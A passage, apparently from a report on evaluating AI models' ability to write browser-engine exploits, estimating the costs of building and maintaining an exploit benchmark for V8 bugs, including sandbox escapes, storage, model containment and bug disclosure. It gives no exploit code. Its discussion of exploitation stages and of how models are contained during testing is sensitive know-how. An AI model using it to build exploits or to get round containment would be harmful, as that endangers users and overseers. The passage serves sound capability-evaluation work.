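The assessor could make addrof and fakeobj the goal instead of code execution. With the heap sandbox off, this saves only about two of the eight days that a typical success takes. The larger saving comes from spending less time on failed attempts. If the easier goal lets experts succeed on 40% of crashes with a ten-day cutoff, and a success takes six days, a validated task takes 21 expert-days and costs $31,500, about half as much as in the original example.

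Checking is also cheaper because software can do it. Each check in ExploitBench runs the submitted program 12 times and takes a few seconds at most. Mythos Preview's 123 runs cost about $720 per bug when divided among the 35 bugs on which it gained some ability inside the sandbox, and $1,390 per bug when divided among those it took to code execution.

The case for stopping early is stronger with the heap sandbox on, since an expert without a known escape might need another 20 days to find one. But if all the tasks use the same version of V8, the escape has to be found only once. Finding it would take 20 days, and adapting it to 30 bugs at two days each would take another 60. The 80 days would cost $120,000, a modest addition to a $1.9 million budget.

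The drawback is that strong models already reach this stage on most bugs, at least when they have the fix. An assessor could use a set of tasks that ends at addrof and fakeobj to compare weaker models, but would learn little from it about the strongest.

### Costs beyond expert labour

Some costs are the same however the assessor validates the tasks. For example, one engineer working for three months at $1,000 a day would cost about $65,000, which is 3% of the expert-only budget but more than half of the AI-first budget.

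A task is useful only while the exact vulnerable version of the engine still runs. Each ExploitBench task takes up about 80 gigabytes, so 30 tasks need 2.4 terabytes, which costs perhaps $50 a month to store. Setting up the builds takes more work, because a rebuilt engine can behave differently if any of the software it depends on has changed. Lee and Brumley fixed the version of every component they could identify, down to the date of the operating system's packages. Assessors who collect crashes from public reports will also have to discard many of them. Wang and colleagues kept 185 of 403 V8 candidates, and at that rate 100 usable crashes would require almost 220 candidates.

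Thirty working exploits for a browser engine would be valuable to a thief, especially if users don't yet have the fixes. The assessor needs to store them on an isolated system, limit access to a few people and record who opens what. The assessor also needs to contain the models. Wang and colleagues blocked their models' internet access except for a short list of sites that supply software packages and build tools.

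**Reporting unfixed bugs.** Wang and colleagues used only bugs that already had fixes, and promised to withhold details of any new ones they found until there was a patch or the usual 90 days had passed. An assessor who starts from fresh crashes should report them at once, because keeping a bug secret to protect a test would leave users exposed. But then the vendor may publish a fix long before the experts finish. Completing 1,290 expert-days of work within 90 calendar days would take about 20 full-time engine specialists, which is probably more than anyone could hire.

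**Replacing old tasks.** Tasks become less useful as fixes and exploits become public, since newer models may have learned from them. Keeping a task private only helps if nobody who has seen it shares it. METR labels each task by how much of it is public, but the HCAST contributor points out that METR could not know whether someone had reused a "fully private" task elsewhere. Each year, replacing a third of a 30-task set would cost another $645,000 with the expert-only method or $37,500 with the AI-first method.
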